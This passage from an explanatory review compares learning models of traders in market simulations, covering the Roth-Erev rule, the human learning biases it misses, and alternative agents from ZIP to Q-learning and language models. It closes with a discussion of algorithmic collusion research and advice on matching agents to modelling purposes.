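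Reinforcement and belief learning are hard to tell apart in matching pennies. When a player wins with heads, tails would have lost, so both theories credit only heads. They differ only after a loss, when a belief learner credits tails and a reinforcement learner credits neither. Near equilibrium, wins and losses even out for both actions, and the remaining differences are small compared with the randomness of the choices. Ichimura and Bracht show formally that if play in matching pennies matches the equilibrium, the best estimate of λ is zero and the data contain no information about δ, the parameter that separates the two theories. Games with a mixed equilibrium, which supply most of the evidence for the rule, are therefore poorly suited to deciding between the two theories.

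The choice of fitting method also introduces errors. Ichimura and Bracht simulated reinforcement learners and tried to recover their parameters. Next-round likelihood worked well with 40 pairs of players. Fitting the whole path of play recovered the players' starting tendencies better, but its estimates of memory and payoff sensitivity were about 1.5 to 3 times as spread out. When they averaged choices over blocks of rounds, as Erev and Roth had done, some estimates remained substantially biased even in the largest samples. Sarin and Vahid noticed that the ranking of two models can also reverse when a researcher divides 80 rounds into four blocks instead of eight.

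Fitting one set of parameters to people who differ can also bias the comparison towards reinforcement learning, as Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006. Suppose half of all sellers ask a high price 80 per cent of the time, the other half do so 20 per cent of the time, and nobody learns anything. A seller who asked the high price yesterday probably belongs to the first group, so the chance that she asks it again is 0.68. For a seller who asked the low price, it is 0.32. If a researcher fits the same parameters to everyone, this repetition looks like reinforcement. It doesn't improve the fit of belief learning, whose forecasts depend on what opponents did. Pooled estimates of δ, the weight people give to missed payoffs, are therefore likely to be too low, and the true value may be above the typical estimate of 0.5.

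People may also change their decision rule as they gain experience, in which case no single set of parameters would describe even one person. Salmon found support for such changes in a follow-up experiment designed to avoid the weakness of the usual tests, reported in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*.

Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, compared a rule like Roth and Erev's with belief-based models in games where one player has information the other lacks, and found that both kinds of model predicted play that circles the equilibrium. A modeller who only needs to know that prices will cycle could use either.

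### Differences between traders

The most direct evidence about traders comes from Chen and Hsieh's *Reinforcement Learning in Auction Experiments*, which estimated a Roth-Erev rule separately for each of 120 people. The participants traded an asset in six experimental prediction markets of 20 people each, over 12 to 14 rounds of seven minutes. In five of the markets, some participants had inside information about the asset's final value.

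Chen and Hsieh modelled how heavily a trader relied on limit orders, which wait in the market at a stated price, rather than market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. They did not model the choice of price. Their version has three actions, takes the logarithm of profits and uses exponential choice, so its parameters are r, e and λ.

The estimates covered almost the whole possible range. Some traders seemed to forget nearly everything each round and others almost nothing. The average r in a market ranged from 0.24 to 0.47 and the average e from 0.56 to 0.65, both well above the values that best fitted laboratory games. Neither parameter differed significantly between markets, and the only significant difference between traders with different information was in r. Chen and Hsieh concluded that the parameters reflect personality. The five top earners in a market had an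 average e of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the bottom five.

With three actions, learning stops at e = 2/3. An average trader with e at 0.6 gives 40 per cent of each payoff to the action she chose and 30 per cent to each of the others, so she hardly learns. The bottom earners' average e is above 2/3, where success makes an action less likely. By these estimates, many people did not respond to their profits in the way the rule assumes.

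Much of the spread could also be noise. Chen and Hsieh estimated three parameters for each person from at most 14 choices. In Ichimura and Bracht's simulations, estimates of the memory parameter from a single pair playing 50 rounds had a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.43, depending on the true values, even though all the simulated players in a set were identical. Noise would not vary with the market design either, so the lack of differences between markets does not show that the parameters are personal traits. The link with earnings is more suggestive, but profits also enter the learning rule, so the estimates and the earnings are not independent.

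A modeller can allow for differences between traders without knowing exactly how large they are by drawing each trader's e from a wide range. This would mix quick learners with traders who ignore their results, whereas giving every trader the average e of about 0.6 would produce a market of people who barely learn. If the two markets reach different prices, using a single typical value of e is not a safe simplification.

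## Human behaviour the rule gets wrong

People depart from the Roth-Erev rule in ways that better estimates of each trader's r, e and s(1) cannot fix. The clearest evidence comes from experiments, many of them run by Erev, in which people choose repeatedly between a few options and learn only from the results.

### Losses and added constants

In Bereby-Meyer and Erev's experiment, people guessed 500 times which of two events would happen next, and one event happened 70 per cent of the time. One group earned 4 points for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. Another won 2 points for a right guess and lost 2 for a wrong one, and a third got nothing for a right guess and lost 4 for a wrong one. A right guess was always worth 4 points more than a wrong one, yet the people who could not lose points chose the more common event significantly less often than the others.

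A rule that subtracts the smallest possible payoff turns all three pairs into 0 and 4, so it predicts no difference between the groups. The obvious alternative leaves payoffs unchanged and treats zero as a fixed line between reward and punishment. The table shows how a learner using this alternative would perform with these payoffs, with two pairs from a later experiment, and with an extreme pair that Erev and colleagues proposed in 1999 as a thought experiment.

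| Payoffs for a wrong and a right guess | Average payoff, commoner event | Average payoff, rarer event | Learner with a fixed zero | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Learns | Slower |
| −2, 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Learns fast | Faster |
| −4, 0 | −1.2 | −2.8 | Ends up guessing at random | Faster |
| 2, 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Learns more slowly than with 0, 4 | Slower |
| −6, −2 | −3.2 | −4.8 | Ends up guessing at random | Slower |
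| 100, 104 | 102.8 | 101.2 | Picks the commoner event 52% of the time after 500 guesses | Not tested |

When a wrong guess pays −4 and a right one pays 0, no guess adds to a propensity. Wrong guesses push both propensities down to the tiny positive floor, where the two guesses remain equally likely. When the payoffs are 100 and 104, a wrong guess earns almost as much reinforcement as a right one.

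Erev and Roth's earlier fix was an adjustable reference point. The model counts each payoff as its difference from this point, which starts at zero and moves towards the payoffs a person receives. With their parameter values, it moves 2 per cent of the way towards a payoff below it and 1 per cent of the way towards one above it. For a person who guesses right 70 per cent of the time, it settles at about 2.15 when the payoffs are 0 and 4, and at about −1.85 when they are −4 and 0. In both cases, a right guess then counts as a gain of about 1.85 and a wrong one as a loss of about 2.15. The groups differ only in the early rounds, when people with payoffs of 0 and 4 are never punished for a mistake.

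This model reproduced the slower learning, but it fails for payoffs of 100 and 104. The reference point takes about 390 guesses to reach 100. After the first 100 guesses it is still at about 65, and the propensities have accumulated about 6,500 points, split almost evenly between the two events. Later gains and losses of a few points are too small relative to that total to shift the odds. The model therefore predicts very slow learning even if one event always happens.

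Erev and colleagues then tested milder versions, with payoffs of 2 and 6 or −6 and −2. The model predicted a large difference between them, but people learned about as slowly with both as with 0 and 4. The researchers also added 50 rounds that paid zero whatever people chose, to bring zero into the range of payoffs, but this made no difference. Psychologists have suggested that possible losses make people more attentive, but that alone would have made them learn quickly from −6 and −2. The effect seems to be confined to payoffs close to zero.

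Two further changes to the rule did reasonably well. One speeds up both forgetting and the adjustment of the reference point when recent reinforcements are large compared with their usual variation. The other replaces running totals with average payoffs and adds a strategy of picking whichever option has produced losses less often. The second fitted the guessing tasks better, with a squared error (times 100) of 0.12 against 0.17, but the first predicted the twelve games of the 1998 study better, at 0.71 against 0.95. Erev and colleagues concluded that even a rough version of the right principles may be enough.

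Possible losses also have a modest effect in games. In a two-player game of 500 rounds, people chose the option that had paid more on average so far in 63 per cent of rounds when a win paid 1 and a loss paid 0, and in 68 per cent when the payoffs were 0.5 and −0.5.

### Rare outcomes and variable payoffs

People who read a description of a gamble tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that feedback reverses this bias, and most people come to behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

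Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, had students choose between two buttons 200 times. One always paid 10 points. The other paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost about 90, for an average of about 9. The students chose the safe button 49 per cent of the time and did not improve with practice. This is weak evidence by itself because the averages are so close. But a different group of students faced the same choice with the signs reversed, so that one button always lost 10 and the other usually lost 20 but won about 90 one time in ten. These students learned to avoid the risky button, even though it was now slightly better on average.

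The three-parameter rule handles the second task differently. After the program subtracts the smallest payoff, −20, the sure loss counts as 10 and the rare win as 110. Suppose an agent with r = 0.10 and e = 0.20 has learned to choose the sure loss 80 per cent of the time. One rare win raises the probability of the risky button from 0.20 to 0.53, because the rule adds payoffs in proportion to their size and the win counts for as much as eleven sure losses.

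One simple explanation for this behaviour is that people recall only a few past outcomes. If a student draws five past results of the risky button from memory at random, the chance that none is the rare one is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Without the rare result, the risky button looks better in the first task and worse in the second. The model therefore predicts that she takes it 59 per cent of the time in the first task and 41 per cent in the second. Students actually took it 51 per cent of the time in the first task.

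Models of this kind did well in the choice prediction competitions that Erev, Roth and others organised, in which researchers forecast choices in problems not used to fit the models. In the organisers' best model for a competition on market entry games, players often repeat their last choice, and otherwise judge options by combining payoffs from a small sample of past rounds with the overall average payoff.

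Reliance on small samples does not explain the choices in Yechiam and Busemeyer's third task. One button paid 100 on average with a standard deviation of 354, and the other paid about 25 with little variation and never lost money. The first button paid more in 58 per cent of direct comparisons, so even someone who recalled a single result from each would usually choose it. Students chose it only about 35 per cent of the time, and less often as they gained experience, probably because it lost money in about 39 per cent of tries.

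The Roth-Erev rule does not capture this avoidance. If the worst payoff so far is −600, the two buttons give average reinforcements of 700 and 625, so an agent stays close to even odds and drifts slowly towards the risky one. *Loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity, and the effect of experience on repeated decisions* (2008) proposes a model that combines reliance on small samples with diminishing sensitivity. A gain of 1,000 then counts for much less than ten gains of 100, and the effect grows as payoffs vary more. Large occasional gains therefore do less to make up for frequent losses.

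Yechiam and Busemeyer also estimated each person's memory parameter separately for each task, using an updating rule like Erev and Roth's. The estimates for the same person in different tasks were uncorrelated. A value of r fitted to a calm market may therefore help little in predicting how the same traders behave in a volatile one.

### Reacting to change

People can abandon a habit far faster than an agent with a long history of payoffs. In *Learning to Respond*, Shor (2001) had people play a monopolist choosing a quantity from 0 to 100. They saw their profit every second for ten minutes and knew nothing about demand. At first the best quantity was 40, which earned 60 a second. After seven minutes demand changed without warning, and the best quantity became 60, which earned 100. The median participant found it within 100 seconds.

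By then, an agent using the basic rule and earning about 50 a second would have propensities totalling more than 20,000. One second at the new best quantity would add 100, less than half a per cent of that total. The table gives Shor's squared errors for several models, each with one set of parameters for all 56 participants. Choosing at random among the ten quantities that Shor gave the models produces a squared error of 0.900.

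| Model | Error before the change | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Roth-Erev rule | 0.829 | 0.906 |
| Three-parameter rule | 0.826 | 0.859 |
| Basic rule with a moving reference point | 0.725 | 0.955 |
| Basic rule that resets after a change | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| Satisficing | 0.705 | 0.879 |

The basic rule predicted worse than random choice after the change. The moving reference point, added to handle losses, helped a great deal before the change but made adaptation worse afterwards. Profit at the old best quantity rose from 60 to about 88, so an agent whose reference point was near 60 took the increase as a reason to stay there.

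The resetting model came from participants, who told Shor that they ignored their old results once the payoffs had clearly changed. It returns all propensities to their starting values when profits stop matching what each quantity used to earn. In the satisficing model, a person repeats an action while it pays at least as much as she aspires to. Her aspiration follows her recent profits and occasionally jumps at random, which sets off a new search. Participants similarly searched in bursts, trying the whole range, whereas a Roth-Erev agent experiments a little in every round.

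Shor used the same parameters to predict a second experiment, in which a participant who stayed at the old best quantity would not notice the change. After the change, satisficing scored 0.818 and the three-parameter rule scored 0.871. The three-parameter rule did adapt, but it experimented constantly, which spread its choices too widely. Shor also found that none of the models followed people well over 600 rounds when given all 101 quantities, because the models treated each quantity as unrelated to its neighbours.

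Shor's payoffs contained no noise, so a change in profit could only mean that demand had changed. Real sellers have to tell a shift in demand from a bad week. Shor also cites evidence that corporate leaders often keep a strategy that used to work after the market has changed, so a simulated firm that adapts slowly is sometimes realistic.

### Overreacting to recent outcomes

Discarding old evidence can also keep people from learning when nothing has changed. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich had people bid for an object whose value to its seller, v, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The object was worth v + k to the buyer, where k was 3 for some people and 6 for others. A computer playing the seller accepted any bid above v.

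A bid of b succeeds with probability b/10, and the objects it wins are worth b/2 to the seller on average. The expected profit is therefore

(b/10) × (b/2 + k − b) = (kb − b²/2)/10

This is largest when b = k. At the other extreme, a buyer who expects the last seller's value to come up again bids that value. Her bids average 5 whether k is 3 or 6. When k is 3, she loses 0.17 a round on average, while the best bid would earn 0.45.

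Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that a learning model that discounts old results heavily explained people's bids better than any of three equilibrium theories. After a lot of experience, people still reacted strongly to the last round and kept making mistakes.

The basic Roth-Erev rule never discounts old payoffs, so in a fixed task like this it should eventually favour the best bid. The three-parameter rule can reproduce the human mistake if r is large enough. With k at 3, bids of 3 and 5 earn 0.45 and 0.25 on average, but single results vary by about 1. A buyer would need roughly 180 tries of each bid to tell them apart reliably, and a memory that halves every seven rounds holds far less evidence than that. Market modellers who choose a small r to make prices settle are therefore removing a weakness that people really have.

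Telling buyers the object's value after every round, even when the seller refused, made little difference. Neither did letting them bid to ten sellers at once and showing them every result. But when they saw only the averages over the ten sellers, they got most of the way to the best bid. Limited memory alone can't explain this, since the detailed records contained everything in the averages. People seem to have trouble summarising many results in their heads. A trading firm whose software reports average profit by price might therefore learn much better than these buyers did, and a small r would suit it.

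Heavy weight on recent results and reliance on small samples from memory both lead people to neglect rare events, and the two are hard to tell apart. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, note that tests of these rival explanations had reached contradictory conclusions. Their predictions differ most clearly just after a rare event. A person who relies on the latest results should react strongly and then forget, while one who samples all her past at random should react only slightly.

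### Results the agent did not earn

A Roth-Erev agent also ignores what other actions would have paid and what others earned. Camerer and Ho's estimates suggest that people give a missed payoff about half the weight of a received one. In Duffy and Hopkins's market entry game, people split into those who entered and those who stayed out much sooner when they could see each other's choices. EWA takes account of missed payoffs but not of others' earnings, and only for agents who can find out what they missed.

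Extra information does not always change behaviour. Erev and colleagues repeated their guessing task with people who saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were predicting anything. The results were much the same as when people saw which event had happened and so knew what the other guess would have earned. Telling Fudenberg and Peysakhovich's buyers the value of objects they had refused did not help them much either. Ignoring such information is probably harmless when a person has two options and tries both often. It is more serious when a trader has 30 prices and could learn from a rival's success at one she has not tried for months.

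### Why Erev moved on

Erev and Barron's *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies* (2005) starts from three robust departures from maximising: varying payoffs push choices towards randomness, people underweight rare events, and they avoid losses. Its model still follows the law of effect, but it reinforces ways of choosing, such as avoiding whichever option has lost most often, instead of the options themselves.

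Erev's later work relies more on small samples of experience. In *From anomalies to forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and colleagues sought a single model for choices from descriptions and from experience, where the biases run in opposite directions. In *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization* (2023), Erev, Ert and colleagues produced six pairs of contradictory biases by changing the incentives while presenting the choice in the same way. Neither a theory that assigns a separate bias to each setting nor a rule that only adds up payoffs can explain that result.

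In *Maximization, learning, and economic behavior*, Erev and Roth argue that institutions designed for rational people tend to work when the intended behaviour gives the best payoff both on average and most of the time. People learn such behaviour quickly. When the option that is best on average usually gives the worse result, experience can teach people to avoid it.

### Which failures matter to a market model

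The two conditions conflict most clearly over rare price spikes. Suppose a generator can earn 4 every day with an ordinary offer, or hold out for a high price that earns 100 on one day in 20 and nothing on the rest. Holding out earns 5 on average, so the basic rule would eventually favour it. But a manager who recalls five random days would remember no spike 77 per cent of the time and choose the ordinary offer. A simulated market could therefore contain too many sellers waiting for spikes. If firms rely on forecasts or price histories, it may instead contain too few, since people overweight rare events they read about. Researchers studying spikes should simulate both kinds of seller.

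Loss-making trades matter most for plants or dealers near break-even, where the sign of a payoff affects how fast people learn. Someone who earns a comfortable profit every day is more like the participants with payoffs of 2 and 6, and adding a constant to her profit probably changes little. Losses also matter when a trader can choose a safer alternative, because people may abandon a profitable but erratic strategy that a simulated trader would keep.

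The speed of adjustment is often the main result in a study of a sudden shift in demand. Under the Roth-Erev rule, that speed depends on accumulated propensities, which people may discard. Running the model with and without resetting the propensities at the time of the shift would show how much they affect the result. The reset is less useful when profits are noisy, because the modeller then has to add parameters that determine when an agent thinks the market has changed.

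Some of the other errors largely cancel out in the average price. This happens when many traders overreact to their own luck and each trader's luck is independent, though some good trades still fail. Errors do not cancel when everyone reacts to the same public price, or when the errors lean in one direction, as with buyers who keep bidding close to 5 when the best bid is 3. Adding more simulated traders reduces the random part of such an error but not the bias.

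## Choosing between Roth-Erev and other market agents

A Roth-Erev seller learns only from her own daily profit. She keeps no record of market conditions, so she cannot learn to ask more on cold days, when demand is higher. She does not look ahead, so she reinforces a price that earns well today even if it starts a price war tomorrow. She also ignores market prices and rivals' offers, even when they are public.

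A modeller can fix some of these problems without abandoning the rule. The seller can keep one set of propensities for cold days and another for mild days, though it then updates each set only on days of that kind. The modeller can also define actions relative to a public price, as Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion (2015) did in *Macroeconomies as Constructively Rational Games*. Their simulated workers use the modified rule to choose whether to hold out for 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the wage they expect, which they base on past market wages. What they have learned therefore still applies if every wage doubles. Neither change lets the agents look ahead, so a modeller who needs that has to use a different kind of agent.

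### From random offers to language models

The simplest simulated traders do not learn. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder studied markets of "zero-intelligence" traders, who name random prices but never one that would lose them money. A seller with a unit cost of 10, for example, is equally likely to ask any price from 10 up to the highest the market allows. These markets were highly efficient, which suggested that much of the efficiency came from the auction's rules. A Roth-Erev trader with equal starting propensities and no learning behaves almost identically.

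Random traders do worse in lopsided markets, for example when every seller has the same cost. *Time Matters* (2021) describes how Dave Cliff responded with ZIP (Zero Intelligence Plus). A ZIP seller asks for its cost plus a profit margin, and it raises or lowers the margin after seeing what other traders do. Each time, it moves its asking price a fixed fraction of the way towards a target price taken from the latest market activity. If it is asking 16, the target is 18 and the fraction is 0.3, it moves to 16.6. It can therefore learn from trades it took no part in. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), ZIP traders' profits were in some cases about ten times closer to what they would earn at the competitive price than random traders' profits were.

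The trader in Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut's 1998 model uses the market's record of past offers to form beliefs about the chance that someone will accept each price. It multiplies that chance by the profit and picks the price with the highest result. Suppose buyers have accepted 90 per cent of asks at 14, 70 per cent at 16 and 40 per cent at 18. A seller with a cost of 10 would expect profits of 3.6, 4.2 and 3.2, so it would ask 16.

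In individual evolutionary learning, developed by Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard, a trader keeps a pool of possible offers, typically 100. Before each move she replaces a few at random. She then repeatedly draws two offers from the pool and copies whichever would have earned more under current conditions, so more profitable offers replace less profitable ones. Finally, she draws an offer to make, favouring those with higher hypothetical profits. Like an EWA learner, she counts profits she could have made as well as those she did make, so she can compare many prices without trying each one.

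Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, adds both a memory of conditions and a view of the future. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state of the market, such as the prices that she and her rival asked yesterday, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action a in state s. After earning R and finding the market in a new state s′, she updates one entry:

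Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + β × the highest entry in row s′]

The step size α is the share of the old estimate that the agent replaces, and β, often 0.95, discounts future profits. The last term adds the later consequences of an action to its estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and sometimes a random one. With only one state and β at zero, each entry is a weighted average of past profits, and the agent needs no more information than a Roth-Erev trader.

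Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can take in many variables at once and choose any price instead of one from a list. It is normally used to find the best strategy, but Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to imitate imperfect people. Their agents are penalised for departing from a habitual pattern of choice. An agent with no penalty approaches full optimisation, and as the penalty grows, the agent keeps more closely to its habits. Evans and Ganesh draw the penalties from a normal distribution, so a market of 100 different agents needs two fitted numbers instead of 100. They report that their model predicted people's decisions in controlled experiments significantly better than standard reinforcement learning or equilibrium benchmarks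 did.

A language-model trader receives its situation as a text prompt. In a double auction, the prompt contains the trader's valuation or cost, the best current bid and ask, and the history of offers, along with instructions to maximise profit and return a price. The modeller doesn't have to fit any learning parameters, but has no formula to explain the result.

### Several kinds of trader in one market

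In *Auctions, evolution, and multi-agent learning*, Phelps, Cai and colleagues asked which strategies traders would end up with if they could switch. They simulated double auctions with different mixtures of strategies and recorded the profits. They then assumed that strategies with above-average profits spread according to the replicator equation.

In one auction, 12 traders could use the Roth-Erev rule, Gjerstad and Dickhaut's method or truthful bidding. All the traders ended up using Gjerstad and Dickhaut's method from 94 per cent of random starting mixtures of the three strategies. The rest led to a mixture of 88 per cent truthful traders and 12 per cent Roth-Erev traders. The Roth-Erev rule lost by a thin margin, though. When Phelps and colleagues moved 2.5 per cent of each rival strategy's payoffs to the Roth-Erev traders, 61 per cent of starting mixtures led to a market where everyone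 used the rule.

They then used a genetic algorithm to search for an improved version. The search could draw on the original rule, the modified rule, single-state Q-learning and random choice, and it selected Q-learning. A modeller who likes the rule because it needs little information therefore has a strong alternative in single-state Q-learning, which needs no more.

The ranking also depends on the type of auction. In a second comparison, ten traders chose between truthful bidding, the Roth-Erev rule and a simplified ZIP. They were tested in a clearing house like the one in the 2001 electricity study and in a continuous auction, which makes a trade as soon as a bid meets an ask. The table gives the share of starting mixtures that led everyone to each strategy, and the efficiency of the market once all had adopted it.

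| Strategy | Clearing house: share of starts | Clearing house: efficiency | Continuous auction: share of starts | Continuous auction: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding | 38% | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| Roth-Erev rule | 11% | 99% | 70% | 97% |
| Simplified ZIP | 51% | 99% | 25% | 94% |

The 70 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Gjerstad and Dickhaut's method was not among the choices.

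The type of trader can also determine whether a market rule appears to work. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, tested a rule under which the auctioneer keeps a running estimate of the competitive price and rejects bids below it and asks above it. With random traders, the typical gap between trading prices and the competitive price fell from 15.6 to 9.4 per cent, and efficiency dropped only from 95.7 to 93.3 per cent. With Gjerstad and Dickhaut's traders, the same rule cut efficiency from 99.2 to 84.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so efficiency must have been very low in some runs. Tests with random traders alone would not have revealed this loss. Phelps and colleagues report that a looser version of the rule, which tolerates offers slightly on the wrong side of the estimate, did no harm to Gjerstad and Dickhaut's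 traders.

Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion compared the modified rule with Q-learning and two planning methods in a small economy where ten consumers and three firms trade labour and goods for 1,000 periods. In the rolling-horizon method, an agent forecasts wages and prices for the next 5 or 20 periods, chooses the best decision for that span, and repeats this each period. Adaptive dynamic programming uses a fitted formula to estimate the value of each situation over the entire future.

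An all-knowing planner could give each consumer a utility of 2.08 per period. The rolling horizon method did best overall, but consumer utility settled at only about 0.5 in one of its good cases. It fell to about −1.0 with forecasts based only on the latest prices and a wider range of choices. When all agents used the same method, adaptive dynamic programming, the most elaborate one, did worst. In the mixed cases, firms earned most with a rolling horizon whatever method consumers used, but consumers facing Q-learning firms did best by also using Q-learning.

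As Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion point out, long memories helped partly because the economy started at the planner's solution. Agents who averaged over all past prices therefore included the prices from that solution in their average.

The parameters also put the modified rule at a disadvantage. Consumers had 18 possible decisions and an e of 0.95. With r at 0.05, the value in all the mixed cases, e was above its bound of r(K − 1) = 0.85, so the propensity of a neglected decision grew by about 0.6 per cent per period. After about 125 periods, a neglected decision with a propensity of 1 would overtake one that had a payoff of 2.08 every time. These consumers could not have settled on a good decision even if they had found one, so their results are weak evidence of how the rule performs with suitable parameters.

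### Comparisons with human traders

*IEL-CDA Model* (Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated traders with people in continuous double auctions. Five buyers and five sellers traded in rounds of 75 or 90 seconds. The experimenters shifted and reshuffled the valuations and costs before each round so that every round felt like a new market. People could trade one unit each in one experiment and three in the other. Simulated traders made about as many offers per round as people did. The table gives the average efficiency.

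| Traders | One unit each | Three units each |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| Random traders | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| Individual evolutionary learning | 86.3% | 76.0% |
| Revised version | 85.5% | 67.8% |

Random traders did far worse here than in Niu and colleagues' auctions, probably because they had so little time. In the three-unit market they averaged four offers each, whereas Niu and colleagues ran 50 rounds of offers a day. Any claim that random traders make a market efficient should therefore include the number of offers they were allowed.

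The revised version of evolutionary learning adds two rules. Traders with more to gain make offers sooner, as people did in the experiments. No trader accepts a price worse than both of the last two trades, which Anufriev and colleagues assume because traders probably expect terms as good as the recent ones. Across eight measures, including price and the order of trades, this was the only model whose averages did not differ significantly from the human ones. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the two experiments had only 23 and 24 rounds. The researchers also chose the memory of two trades because it fitted best, though they checked that the same value worked in both experiments.

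The study did not include Roth-Erev traders, but they would probably have behaved much like the random traders. A trader who makes between two and four offers in a new market has almost no payoffs to learn from, so her starting propensities determine nearly all of her choices. Roth-Erev learning is better suited to markets that repeat under stable conditions.

Ignoring rivals' offers may matter less in such markets. In an earlier experiment, *The Role of Information in a Continuous Double Auction* (2022), Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues showed some people only the previous round's average price and others every individual offer. The better-informed groups traded less efficiently at first, but the difference disappeared in later rounds.

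Language models have so far been poor substitutes for people in this kind of market. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put three of them into Vernon Smith's 1962 auction, where the competitive outcome is six trades at $2.00. The table shows the fifth and last round, with the models' figures averaged over ten runs.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical gap from $2.00 | Efficiency |
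|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to human behaviour. GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers by one cent and never closed the gap between bid and ask. The human figures come from a single session, but prices in that session converged steadily, while those of the two larger models did not. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had reached the conclusion in its title from experiments in finance. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so a modeller would have to repeat the test with the model she plans to use.

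### Why the choice matters for collusion

The choice of agent matters most in research on algorithmic collusion, in which independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Firms that collude without an agreement usually rely on the threat that if one undercuts, the others will cut their prices too, until the gain from undercutting is gone.

Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 10. One buyer comes each day, pays up to 18, and goes to the cheaper seller, or tosses a coin if prices are equal. If both ask 18, each earns 4 a day on average. If one seller drops to 16, she earns 6 that day. Her rival retaliates by asking 12 for the next two days, she matches that price, and each earns an average of 1 a day before both return to 18. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, staying at 18 is worth 80, compared with 76.4 for undercutting.

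A Q-learner who has learned these values keeps asking 18. A Roth-Erev seller credits 6 to the price of 16 and attributes the two bad days to 12, the price she was asking at the time. A rival who also uses the basic rule cannot retaliate, because she does not know what anyone asked. Keeping separate propensities for each possible pair of yesterday's prices would let a rival learn different responses to different prices, but the first seller would still credit only today's profit, so she would not take the threat of retaliation into account.

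The best-known evidence that learning programs collude comes from a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. The average price was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium price for a single round and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. When they forced one seller to undercut for one period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices then returned to their earlier pattern. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this drop and recovery as reward and punishment.

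Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested that interpretation with learning switched off. In 960 pairs, forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level also made the rival cut prices. When they matched sellers from different pairs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the sellers had learned a convention with one partner, not a strategy that works with any rival. Undercutting for one period did not raise profits in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised them by 17.5 per cent on average. By this account, prices stayed high because the sellers did not try the deviations that would have been profitable.

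Other algorithms may learn real deterrence. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used deep reinforcement learning in a similar market with two sellers. Prices could reach a collusive level within 50,000 periods, and in 36 per cent of simulations the learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods would take nearly six years, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's two million periods would take 228 years.

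Prices can also be too high when no agent can punish another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) identifies two causes of excessive prices, learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) isolates one statistical mistake. In its simulated financial market, Q-learning traders place orders that are too small even with no rival present, and the shortfall grows with the square root of the step size. With rivals present, this restraint would look like collusion. Traders that also update their estimates for orders they did not place learn the best order.

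The same caution applies to the AMES generators, which raised prices when their offers became correlated. Their learning rule has no memory of what others offered, so punishment cannot explain the high prices. Competitive prices among Roth-Erev traders also do not show that a market is safe from collusion, because these traders cannot collude in the usual way, by threatening to punish one another. In one electricity comparison cited by Guerci and Rastegar, Q-learning sellers in markets of two or three reached the equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, where threats can sustain high prices. Kell and colleagues found that Q-learning and the Roth-Erev rule are both common in electricity models, so the difference between them affects a large share of that literature.

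The question matters in practice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from German petrol stations that margins rose in local two-firm markets when both firms used pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Matching the agent to the purpose

A control run with random or truthful traders is usually worth adding, as in the sensitivity test. The table lists a suggested agent and further check for each purpose.

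| Purpose of the model | Suitable agent | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the market's rules achieve by themselves | Random traders who avoid losses | Vary the number of offers each trader can make, and give all sellers the same cost |
| Show how people with little information adapt over many similar rounds | Roth-Erev rule | Vary r, e, s(1) and K together, and compare with Q-learning that has a single state |
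| Test new rules for an auction with public offers | ZIP or Gjerstad and Dickhaut's traders | Repeat with random and Roth-Erev traders |
| Reproduce human trading in a new market | Revised evolutionary learning | Compare the whole spread of prices and efficiency with human data, as well as the averages |
| Study traders who plan ahead, for example by holding stocks | Rolling horizon | Start the market far from its best outcome |
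| Ask whether sellers could sustain high prices | Q-learning or deep reinforcement learning, with rivals' past prices in the state | Match sellers from separate runs, calculate the most profitable deviation, and let agents learn from prices they did not choose |
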